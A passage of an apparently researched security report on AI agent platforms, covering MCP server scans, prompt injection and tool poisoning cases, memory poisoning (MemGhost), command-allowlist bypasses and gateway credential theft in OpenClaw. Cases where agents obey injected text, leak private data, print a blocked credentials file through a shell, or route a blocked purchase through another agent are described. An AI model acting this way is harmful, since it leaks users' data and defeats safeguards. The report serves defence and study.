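Padilla found that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth can still require another kind of login, such as a fixed password-like token. Only the third scan directly counted servers that let a caller use tools without any credentials, and it found 106 out of 464 (23 per cent). Padilla also reports testing only servers that required no authentication, so the sample was bound to contain few with OAuth. The findings also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three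 days later. In the registry, 41 per cent of servers with several versions had silently changed their description or destination between versions.

He and colleagues started from 119 CVE records that mentioned MCP. They removed duplicates, incomplete entries and the many records in which "MCP" stood for something else, which left 24 flaws, 21 of them high or critical. The set is too small and selective to show how common any type of flaw is. It omits the MCP Inspector and mcp-remote flaws, which the paper mentions elsewhere, and labels none of its cases as SSRF. Shi and colleagues searched for the same term in the same month, got 116 records and kept 35 flaws in open-source servers. Of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues kept, 11 were in servers and the rest were in clients and software kits.

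| Study | What it examined | Method | Main result | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, cited by Kraishan | 1,899 open-source servers | Automated code analysis | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities | Kraishan cites no error rate |
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers | Text patterns | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction | 44% of hand-checked findings were false |
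| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Code analysers | 86.0% with any weakness | Figure not corrected for false alarms |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet | Live tests | 68 confirmed flaws | False alarm rate not measured |
| He and colleagues | 119 CVE records | Manual selection | 24 flaws, 21 of them high or critical | Two well-known flaws missing |

### Which classes come first

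Command injection and path traversal are the most common flaws in public disclosures, while missing authentication is the most common finding in scans. Both rankings depend on how flaws are found and reported. A researcher who finds command injection can demonstrate a takeover, name the faulty version and request a CVE. A missing login may be a mistake in a single installation, in which case there is no faulty version to name in an advisory. But a scanner can detect a missing login far more easily than it can trace whether input reaches a shell command.

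Kraishan's results don't include path traversal because it wasn't one of the eight classes the scanner checked for. Kumar and colleagues did check for it, and their tools flagged it in 82 of 222 servers, a count that is also uncorrected. Path traversal may therefore be common in the registry too.

The records don't show the order in which the classes of flaw appeared. MCP Inspector's missing login was an early case, but 20 of the 24 CVE records that He and colleagues studied give only the year of disclosure. The evidence does support the broader conclusion that unchecked input and missing access controls dominated MCP's first two years, though it is still unclear which of the two was more common.

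The studies are even less reliable on tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in 14,353 servers, while Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414. Padilla defined tool poisoning more broadly, to include tools whose definitions changed during a session. Kraishan's scanner used text patterns that could find only overt instructions like those in published demonstrations. The patterns would have little to match if an attacker wrote the same instruction in ordinary words.

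## Outside text that the agent obeys

Tool poisoning and other forms of prompt injection can work on software that has no bugs. The attacker only needs the model to read some text and act on it.

### How a sentence becomes a tool call

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a false statement that she also wants her latest invoices sent to a certain address. The platform fetches the page and adds its text to the context, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Platforms usually label fetched text as coming from a tool, but the label is only a hint. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. If the model takes the statement as part of the request, it calls the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Whether the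 model does this can vary from run to run.

The runtime accepts this call because the tool exists, the arguments have the right format, and the user has allowed the agent to send email. Suwansathit and colleagues add a "context manipulation" stage to the usual steps of an intrusion, because the attacker gains influence before any rule about commands or files applies. A rule can still forbid an action outright, but only if the user doesn't need that action.

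Tool descriptions reach the model in the same way. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, show how this works in FastMCP, a Python toolkit for building MCP servers. The programmer writes a short note inside a function, such as "Add two numbers", and the toolkit uses that note as the tool's description. An attacker who publishes a server can add a sentence to the description telling the model to read a private file and put the contents in its next tool call. The model reads the description even if it doesn't use the tool, so the attack may work without the poisoned tool ever running.

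Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025 with a server that offered a random fact of the day. The agent was also connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server. According to Maheshwar, the malicious server changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages, and the agent then forwarded past chats to the attacker's phone number. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but the model read both servers' descriptions in one context and could call the WhatsApp tools. MCP made this possible by letting users combine tools from unrelated developers.

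### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker can write, and has some way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Even an agent without an email tool can send data out by loading an image, because the image's address can contain the stolen text and the attacker's server can record each address requested from it.

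Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but other harms remain possible. An agent that can't send anything out can still follow instructions on a web page to delete files.

The GitHub demonstration of May 2025 met all three conditions with a single MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account with a public Pacman game and several private projects. The researchers posted an issue on the game, complaining that the author deserved more recognition and asking for a new chapter based on the introductory notes of all the author's projects. They also claimed that the author did not care about privacy, as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports.

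The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The model read the malicious issue, opened the private projects and wrote what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed code change. The pull request was in the game's public project, so anyone could read the names of the private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The agent could read the private data because the user's access token covered the private projects as well as the public one. The untrusted content came from the GitHub issue, and the pull request exposed the data. A programmer could reasonably want an agent to read private projects, read issues and open pull requests. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

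GitHub has since made the attack harder, but hasn't ruled it out. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would block tool calls that put passwords or keys into public projects. That check would have missed much of what the demonstration leaked, such as a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove invisible characters and hidden text from issues by default, but this doesn't stop visible instructions. The same release added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds issues and comments on public projects if they were written by people who lack permission to change the code. This mode removes the untrusted content, including bug reports from strangers, which are often what the user wanted the agent to read.

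### How the attack followed new powers

OpenAI's plugins let ChatGPT read web pages and call outside services in the same conversation. Willison dates a data-theft attack on them to May 2023, two months after their launch. By June 2025, his list of affected products and features had seventeen entries, including Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken out. The model is still as easy to mislead after such a fix, so the next feature that can send data out may bring the problem back.

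Assistants that read email made the attack much easier to deliver, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which became public in June 2025, was a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

In September 2025, the security company Noma showed that an attacker could also use a public web form, submitting a sales enquiry that contained instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's business agent. As Willison recounts, when an employee asked about the enquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into an image's URL. Salesforce loaded images only from domains it trusted, but the registration of one had expired, and the researchers had bought it.

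Coding agents can also run shell commands. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page presented as a programming guide. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, read the page and tried to collect the user's cloud credentials. Its file tools blocked access to the credentials file, so the Gemini model printed the file with a shell command instead. It then sent the credentials out through a browser tool, whose default allowlist included a site where anyone can collect incoming requests.

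Two months later, PromptArmor found a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. The attacker's text included the attacker's API key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. A domain allowlist can't block this, because the user's and the attacker's accounts are on the same domain.

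Browser agents can act on any site where the user is logged in. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another, but an agent can read a message on one site and click a button on another. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers found four of seven AI browsers vulnerable to attacks that extracted personal data from the agent.

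In August 2026, the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 problems in browser agents from five companies. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes a calendar invitation that took over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds, because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes another test, in which the researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page led the agent to message every contact in the user's open WhatsApp session and ask them to sign up too, so this kind of attack could spread from one user to the next.

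Zenity also showed that an agent can get a blocked action done through another agent. OpenAI's safety measures stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on a signed-in Amazon account, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. According to Gulf News, they didn't need to inject anything into Rufus. It presumably treated the request as a customer's, which made it a confused deputy. There are still few public reports of this route, and only one of OpenClaw's first 470 advisories concerned communication between agents.

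### The attacks of July 2026

Four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. All four attacks involve an agent with a great deal of access, but they work in different ways, and only one is a clear case of prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues instead that they share one flaw.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, starts one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, when someone clicks a button, but it doesn't check that the click is real. In Manifold Security's attack, another extension fakes the click with six lines of code. According to The Hacker News (2026), that other extension must already be able to run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site. By default the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode Claude reads the data silently.

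A third team poisoned a model during training and found that fewer than ten malicious examples could make a model write insecure code, according to Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026). PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* covers how often outside services change the tools and instructions they give an agent.

MemGhost is an injection attack that uses the agent's stored memory so that one success can affect later conversations. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to a single email. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's model and could not see how the agent reacted. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved a false note in its memory, the user remained unaware of this, and the note influenced the agent's behaviour in a later conversation. One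 of the notes stated that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

The researchers trained a language model to write these emails by testing its attempts on an imitation agent. Each email received a score:

R = R_inj × (R_stl + λ)

R_inj measures how well the agent stored the false note, and R_stl measures how well its visible reply hid this, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant λ gives some credit to an email that plants the note even if the reply reveals the attack, so the model can learn from partial success. An email that plants nothing scores zero, no matter how discreet the reply is. A note in a file that the agent loads every time scores five times as much as one in a file it only sometimes searches.

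MemGhost then generated one email for each of 56 new test cases. Against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, the full attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases when the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and in 75.0 per cent when the user had asked it to. Against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and running Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4 and 48.2 per cent. Simple handwritten requests to silently save the note never worked against either model. A model's resistance to familiar wording is therefore poor evidence that it will resist an email optimised to get past it.

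The success rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary mailbox. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) notes that the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many emails would have passed a spam filter. The researchers had also discarded 92 of their 200 candidate cases, keeping only those in which a false note placed directly in OpenClaw's memory changed its behaviour. Newer models may also resist injection better. Anthropic commissioned a test of 720 injection attempts against its newer models in Claude Code, and none succeeded, although Willison wants more independent confirmation.

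A suspicious user could expose most of the attacks by asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. This request cut the attacks' success rate on OpenClaw from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent. But the agent still stored the false note in 67.9 per cent of cases, so the user would have to read the report and remove the note. The model MiniMax-M2.5 often revealed the attack without being asked, because it printed its private reasoning in its replies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that injections may become harder to notice as agents learn to work with less commentary.

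Another July attack got past a restriction on Claude's chat service. The service's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to identify their user by following links letter by letter. To spell "Anna", Claude would open the link for A, then the one for N, and so on. The site's owner could then read the name from the sequence of visits. Claude had access to details from past conversations, and Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic blocked the attack by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it had fetched.

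In August, the security company Forcepoint described how web pages can poison an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that an agent can store hidden text from a page as a fact and trust it weeks later in an unrelated task.

### Why advisories undercount injection

Prompt injection's share of OpenClaw's advisories barely changed as the total grew. It was 2.6 per cent in February 2026 (5 of 190, as classified by Suwansathit and colleagues) and 2.3 per cent in April. Their examples involve narrow routes, such as folder names, link names and the headers of error logs, which OpenClaw had copied into the model's context. A programmer can clean up or leave out a folder name, but can't do the same to the body of an email that the agent is supposed to read.

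GitHub's server had both a design weakness and an ordinary bug. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not patch the weakness behind the May 2025 attack. Lockdown mode, a defence against that weakness, later turned out to have a bug. When several people shared a server, it used the first user's credentials to decide whom to trust for everyone. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists this bug as CVE-2026-48529, with a range of affected versions and a score of 6.0. A CVE suits this kind of bug better than it suits the design weakness.

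An attack that begins with prompt injection may also be recorded as another kind of flaw. One OpenClaw flaw let a tool call set the address of the gateway, the platform's central broker, and the software would then send its login token to that address. An attacker could use injected text to make the model issue such a call, but Suwansathit and colleagues discuss the flaw under the gateway, where the software failed to check the address. Cyata's attack on Anthropic's Git server could also start with prompt injection, but its three CVEs describe unchecked paths and arguments. Injection makes these ordinary flaws more dangerous because it gives an outsider a way to reach them.

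Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, and sometimes a company gives different answers for different products. Google told a researcher that one way of leaking data from Antigravity was "intended behavior", and it listed data theft through the tool's browser agent as a known issue that earned no reward. Yet it fixed every flaw Zenity reported in Chrome and paid the researchers $1,000. According to SC Media, the other four companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing.

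According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, Perplexity at first saw no security impact in an attack that hid instructions for Comet inside a web address. TechRadar reports that Anthropic classed a second Manifold finding as informational because, it said, only Anthropic's own systems set the value. Injection flaws can enter the public record, as EchoLeak did when it received a CVE. Whether they do depends partly on the vendor, so a low count of recorded flaws may reflect a company's policy more than the safety of its product.

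### Demonstrations and real thefts

The data leaks described above were demonstrations by researchers. They show that an attack was possible against a particular version, but not that criminals used it. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection. He had also predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and in August of that year he still hoped to be proved wrong.

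Smaller thefts could easily have gone unnoticed. A successful injection leaves a log of valid tool calls, and the user may see only an ordinary reply. Even a company that discovers a theft may not be able to tell which of the many texts its agent read caused it, and may choose not to publish what it finds.

Attackers have tried to target real users through text that an agent reads. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill on OpenClaw's public registry that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. Its instructions led the agent to tell its user to install malware. They don't report how many people installed it.

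## Why the same flaws return within one platform

A patch can close an ordinary software flaw, unlike prompt injection in general. OpenClaw's maintainers patched hundreds of ordinary flaws in 2026, yet researchers kept reporting new ones of the same kinds, sometimes within days. A recurrence is a new advisory for a class of flaw that the maintainers had already patched in the same package. OpenClaw's sender checks, command allowlist and gateway show how a patch can fix one flaw and leave similar ones in place.

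### Where OpenClaw's flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues counted OpenClaw's advisories by component in February 2026, when there were 190, and again in April, when there were 470.

| Component | February | April | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | 81 |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | 84 |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | 31 |
| Dispatch of tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | 29 |
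| Sandbox container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | 22 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | 21 |
| Model's context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | 6 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 3 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 |

The command policy, the code that decides whether a shell command may run, had the most advisories in February. Its total then rose from 46 to 77, so researchers were still finding flaws there. Its share of all advisories fell from 24.2 to 16.4 per cent because advisories for the gateway and the messaging channels grew faster. Those two components account for 59 per cent of the 280 advisories added after February. The gateway also had the most advisories rated high or critical, at 54 of its 121.

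Three components received their first advisories after February, for a total of six. The total may be small because researchers had only started to look at those components.

Several counts in the paper's later sections, including 35 channel advisories and 40 gateway advisories, come from the February snapshot. The breakdowns below therefore describe early flaws, and the April additions may have a different mix of causes.

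### Fifteen separate sender checks

OpenClaw had adapters for 15 chat services, and each used its own code to check senders against an allowlist. Chat services usually give each user a permanent ID and a display name or username that the user can change. Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories arose because an adapter accepted the changeable name. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, an agent's owner might allow the user whose ID was "alice". Anyone else on the service could then change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

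Telegram usernames are unique, but a user can give one up. An owner who permitted a friend's username would also permit anyone who claimed it after the friend gave it up. The fix also reversed the project's test for permitted usernames in group chats, so the test now checks that OpenClaw blocks them and requires the numeric ID.

The maintainers also wrote a repair command that looks up the ID behind each username in an owner's settings and saves the ID instead. The command can only find whoever holds the username now, so if a stranger had already claimed a friend's old username, the repair would presumably give the stranger lasting access.

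Each patch removed the unsafe comparison from only one adapter. After Nextcloud was patched, the same mistake remained in the separate code for Telegram, Discord and Matrix. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. That seems right for this mistake, although an error in a shared check would affect all 15 services at once.

Ten more channel advisories were about verifying that a message came from the chat service. Many services sign the messages they deliver so the recipient can detect forgeries. The adapter for Telnyx, a phone and text-message service, didn't check the signature. The adapter for Twilio, a similar service, had an option to skip the check, which its documentation called "less secure". Here too, each adapter needed its own patch. The remaining 12 advisories involved adapters that leaked credentials or passed harmful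 content to the model.

### A command check based on text

When an owner turns on the command allowlist, OpenClaw checks each command before passing it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. OpenClaw has to determine from the text which program will run and with which options. The shell and the programs it starts have their own rules for interpreting that text, and an attacker can exploit any difference between those rules and OpenClaw's to bypass the allowlist. The maintainers patched three such bypasses between 22 and 24 February 2026.

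One bypass used **line continuation**, which lets people spread a long command over several lines. The shell deletes a certain mark at the end of each continued line and joins the pieces. OpenClaw's check didn't join them, so an attacker could hide a forbidden command by splitting it across two lines. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25447* notes that the flaw affected installations whose owners had opted into the allowlist, and so had tried to restrict their agents.

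Another used **multiplexer programs**, which pack many small tools into one file. In BusyBox, for example, the word after the program's name selects the tool, and one tool is a shell that can run any command. If a user chose to always allow a command that used this shell, OpenClaw saved the permission for all of BusyBox. Later commands could then run anything through BusyBox without the user's approval.

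The last of the three used **abbreviated options**. OpenClaw treated some utilities as safe unless a command used their dangerous options, such as a sorting utility's option to start another program. OpenClaw checked for the option's full name, but the utility also accepts a shortened name if only one option matches it. A command could therefore pass the check by using the shortened name.

The maintainers made OpenClaw reject any command that contained a line continuation. They wrote a new module to recognise BusyBox and a similar program, Toybox. They also made the check expand abbreviated options and reject unknown ones. These patches closed the reported bypasses, but OpenClaw was still predicting from a command's text what other programs would do. Any rule the maintainers had not thought of could produce another bypass.

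More bypasses soon followed, many of them involving wrappers. A wrapper is a program that starts another program, perhaps after changing a setting. A security check therefore has to cover both what the wrapper does and the program it starts, and OpenClaw's checks missed the first in some cases and the second in others. GitLab's *GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r* (2026), published on 3 March, describes a flaw in which permission to run a wrapper also allowed any program it started.

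The opposite mistake needed at least three fixes in about three months. (OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month.)

- According to OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, OpenClaw could check the inner program and then run the original command with its wrapper. Version 2026.2.23 fixed this, one release after the fix for line continuation.
- Version 2026.3.11 fixed a similar flaw in the prompt that asks a person for approval. OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* explains that the prompt could show only a harmless inner command, while OpenClaw ran it through a wrapper that an attacker had planted.
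- An advisory republished by Corgea describes the allowlist again checking the inner command while the wrapper still ran. Corgea lists all versions before 2026.5.26 as affected.

Fixing the allowlist in February did not fix the approval prompt, probably because the two were different pieces of code. The prompt worked out what to show in its own way. OpenClaw's separate macOS app had a similar mismatch, although Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25103* (2026) rates it low and notes that default installations were safe.

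Some allowlist flaws had simpler causes. On Linux and macOS, OpenClaw did not apply the limits that owners had set on a program's arguments, according to another advisory copied by Corgea, so permitting a program for one narrow use permitted it for every use. Corgea also records that in versions before 2026.5.12, some shell commands took a path through the code that never reached the allowlist check, so better parsing would not have stopped them.

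OpenClaw's maintainers have since accepted the criticism of text matching, writing in *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* that "String matching is not enough." They report that the approval code now examines commands inside common shell wrappers. For PowerShell, the Windows shell, the code rejects command forms it can't interpret.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell. That would prevent line-continuation tricks, because only a shell joins the lines. It would not stop the other two February bypasses, because BusyBox itself selects which tool to run and the sorting utility itself expands shortened options.

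Similar mismatches affected OpenClaw's handling of files and web addresses. In the February snapshot, eight path traversal advisories involved code that checked a file's location before following links that could lead elsewhere. Seven other advisories involved internal web addresses written in unusual notations that the SSRF check did not recognise. The maintainers describe another variant in which OpenClaw looks up a site's address to check it, then looks it up again to fetch the page, so the site's owner can change the answer in between.

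### Gateway flaws that combined into a takeover

Suwansathit and colleagues show how an attacker could combine flaws in the gateway to take control of the owner's machine. OpenClaw's message-sending code accepted any gateway address its caller gave it. A tool available to the model also accepted any address, so injected text could make OpenClaw send its login token to an attacker's server.

The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway. The gateway let anyone with permission to run commands also rewrite the list of approved commands. The attacker could then add a program to that list and have OpenClaw run it on the owner's machine. No part of OpenClaw checked the whole route from the model's tool call to the final command.

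The maintainers fixed each step separately. They stopped callers of the message code from choosing an address. They limited the tool to the gateway's own port on the local machine and any remote gateway the owner had configured. They also blocked changes to the approved list by this route, which stopped the last step as described. Fixing only the message code would have left the attack working, because the model's tool could still send the token to the attacker. None of the fixes gave OpenClaw a single place to check whether a request should have the authority it was using.

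The paper describes the combined flaws as moderate or high in severity, but OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) rates the approval bypass as critical, at 9.4. It also describes a slightly different method, in which the attacker adds internal approval fields to a request instead of rewriting the list. Both methods required valid gateway credentials, so the chain paired the critical bypass with a less severe flaw that could steal them.

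The model's tool was one of four routes by which OpenClaw could leak gateway credentials, each with its own advisory:

- On 2 February, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reported that the web control page accepted a gateway address from a link. The page connected automatically and sent its stored token, so a user only had to click.
- On 17 February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) reported the unrestricted address in the model's tool, the route used in the attack above.
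- On 3 April, OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) described a flaw in remote setup. If a user declined to trust a gateway that OpenClaw had found, OpenClaw kept its address anyway and sent credentials there.
- On 2 July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a feature for forwarding message actions that could send credentials to a local address supplied by the model.

In each case, OpenClaw sent credentials to an address it should not have trusted. The July flaw was probably much harder to exploit than February's one-click attack, because an attacker would need a program listening on the owner's machine. A class of flaw can therefore return in a less dangerous form, which a simple count of recurrences would not show.

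The counts also depend on which advisory a fix is listed under. Suwansathit and colleagues list the tool's fix under the advisory for the control page, while GitLab lists it under CVE-2026-26322. Anyone who treated the two advisories as one flaw would miss the first recurrence.

### Recurrence in other software

In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens in other packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. They collected advisories for path traversal, command injection, code injection and prototype pollution. Code injection makes a program run an attacker's input as code, and prototype pollution changes properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share. For each advisory, they tried to build a working attack and test it against the patched version. Their trend analysis covers 1,397 advisories up to July 2026.

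They counted an advisory as a recurrence if it met three conditions:

1. An earlier advisory had reported the same class of flaw in the same package.
2. The earlier patch stopped the attack that the researchers had built for that earlier flaw.
3. The new flaw affected a version released after the earlier patch.

Under this definition, the new flaw can be a different bug from the first. It may be in different code, and may have existed before the first patch.

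Recurrences made up 1 to 10 per cent of each year's advisories through 2024, 14 per cent in 2025, and 45 per cent (125 of 278) in 2026. OpenClaw accounted for 50 of those 125. Without OpenClaw, the 2026 share was still 34 per cent (75 of 222), so the rise extended well beyond one project.

A package with many advisories will almost always have a high recurrence rate in this study, because the study covers only four classes of flaw. OpenClaw itself had 50 recurrences among 56 advisories, but at most four of the 56 could be the first of their class in the package. The other 52 or more had to repeat a class, however good the patches were.

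The share of packages with at least one recurrence is a better measure, because a heavily audited package counts only once. Excluding OpenClaw, that share was 21 per cent in 2026, compared with at most 10 per cent in earlier years. It can still rise when researchers search more packages thoroughly, but a handful of projects cannot explain the increase on their own.

Flaws also recurred much sooner in AI agents and tools than in other libraries. For recurrences published since 2025, Afonso and colleagues measured the time since the previous advisory of the same class. The median gap was 11 days for 61 recurrences in AI agents and tools, 80 per cent of which came within a month, and 2.8 years for 42 recurrences in other libraries.

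This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of software. OpenClaw had 50 recurrences, so it must account for most of the 61, and the 11-day figure largely reflects that one project. Its first advisories also appeared around the end of January 2026 and the data ended in July, so its gaps could not be much longer than five months, while decade-old libraries could have gaps of several years. A fairer test would compare agent platforms with other packages in the first year after their first advisory.

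The study leaves out authorization flaws, such as the sender checks that trusted display names. Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 77 were for authorization bypass, more than for path traversal (31) and command injection (30) combined. The study therefore can't show how often OpenClaw's largest class of flaw recurs, or whether it recurs as often elsewhere.

### Possible causes

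Afonso and colleagues consider closer scrutiny, AI-assisted auditing and AI-written code as possible reasons for the rise in recurrences, but they don't establish the cause. OpenClaw's history suggests that narrow patches may also contribute.

**Closer scrutiny** would explain why advisories of the same class arrive so close together, since published flaws guide later searches and audits produce advisories in batches. The JavaScript libraries Handlebars and vm2 each received five advisories within four days. But scrutiny would only explain when people found the flaws, not why the flaws were there.

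**AI-assisted auditing** makes it easier to examine code for flaws, and it fits the evidence from older libraries well. Of the 25 recurrences in those libraries that came after more than a year, 20 appeared between February and May 2026. New tools that could search them all are a more likely explanation than many maintainers of unrelated old projects suddenly writing worse code. Afonso and colleagues cite one AI audit that reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, mostly code injection and prototype pollution, which are two of their four classes. But they did not trace the recurrences in their own data to such audits.

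**AI-written code** could bring back a class of flaw if coding agents repeat mistakes that the maintainers have already fixed elsewhere. Afonso and colleagues cite studies in which coding agents wrote code that worked but was insecure. Their direct evidence is thin. They found signs of AI use in 12 of the 245 patches they could measure from 2026, in 3 from 2025 and in none from earlier years. Many developers don't disclose AI use, so the true number could be higher. More importantly, these signs are in the code that fixed a flaw, so they don't show who or what wrote the flawed code.

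**Local patches**, which fix one place and leave similar code elsewhere, are the best-supported explanation in OpenClaw's case. The sender checks were faulty in many adapters at once, so fixing one left the others for researchers to find. The command policy and the credential leaks show the same pattern across several features. But this evidence comes from selected cases in one project. Local patches could explain a rise across Node.js packages only if patches generally became narrower in 2026, which the study doesn't show.

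Later OpenClaw flaws also seem to have resembled earlier ones, judging by the scanner rules that Zhang and colleagues derived from old advisories. With both scanners, the rules' success rate on later advisories was within four percentage points of their rate on the advisories used to write them. The rules should have done much worse if the later flaws had been entirely new kinds. But a flagged file counted as a success even if the alert was about something else in it, so the flaws may be less similar than the rates suggest.

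Program size may also contribute, because a larger program has more places where the same mistake can occur, and patching one leaves more of them unfixed. In the Node.js study, the median package size rose from roughly 250 lines of code in 2021 and 2022 to about 6,100 in 2026, counting each package once. OpenClaw had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files when Zhang and colleagues scanned it in June.

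Maintainers under pressure may also have little time to search for related flaws. In *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder recalls that five advisories a year were annoying, but fifteen a day "breaks the process". Repeated patching also occurs in software other than agents. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 1,646 records of vulnerabilities in open-source software that took more than one patch to fix.

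Some patches don't work. Afonso and colleagues found 94 advisories whose attack still worked on the version listed as fixed, though some of these advisories may just name the wrong version. For two packages, the attack also worked on the latest release, and those releases had more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week. These failures don't raise the 45 per cent figure, because a flaw counts as recurring only if an earlier patch stopped the original attack.

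To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code. If a recurring flaw was already there when the maintainers patched the earlier one, they missed it, but if it was added later, they or their coding tools made a similar mistake again. Researchers can't tell which happened from publication dates. Narrow patches and close scrutiny probably both contributed to the recurring reports of flaws in OpenClaw's sender checks, because the patches left flaws behind and many people were looking for them.

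OpenClaw's maintainers now treat each advisory as evidence of a wider class of flaw. They have written 148 rules based on past advisories, reports and reviews, and a scanner applies them to proposed code changes. They also moved common file checks into a shared library, so developers don't have to write their own. The scanner can catch a mistake that looks like an old one, but it is less likely to catch an incomplete list of forbidden items, because a list with a missing entry looks like any other list. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even the added rules flagged a relevant file for at most half of the 16 advisories involving such lists.

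## Registries, malicious add-ons and silent changes

Maintainers can patch only the code they control, but agents also use add-ons (skills and MCP servers) that other people write and users find through registries. An add-on's author can attack its users without finding a flaw in the platform.

### How an add-on gains trust

An add-on is published, discovered, installed, loaded and later updated. Attackers can exploit each step, and most early registries checked very little along the way.

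A malicious add-on published in a registry looks like any other listing. ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, at first accepted skills from any GitHub account more than a week old, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. MCP registries were hardly stricter. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review. The test didn't measure how many users would have installed the server or how soon a marketplace would have removed it.

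Weak review matters more because of how MCP starts local servers. OX complained in April 2026 that MCP runs whatever start command it receives, even if the command doesn't start a server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that, according to OX, Anthropic called this expected behaviour and said developers were responsible for checking the input. A user who copies a start command from a registry therefore relies on whoever wrote the entry.

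Users searching for an add-on judge it by its name, description and popularity. An attacker can choose the name and description. Popularity is also little help, since Kraishan found practically no correlation between an MCP server's GitHub stars and the number of problems the scanner flagged in it.

Installing a malicious skill puts the attacker's files on the user's machine. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw copied skills without checking a signature or a hash. A signature shows who published the files, and a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them.

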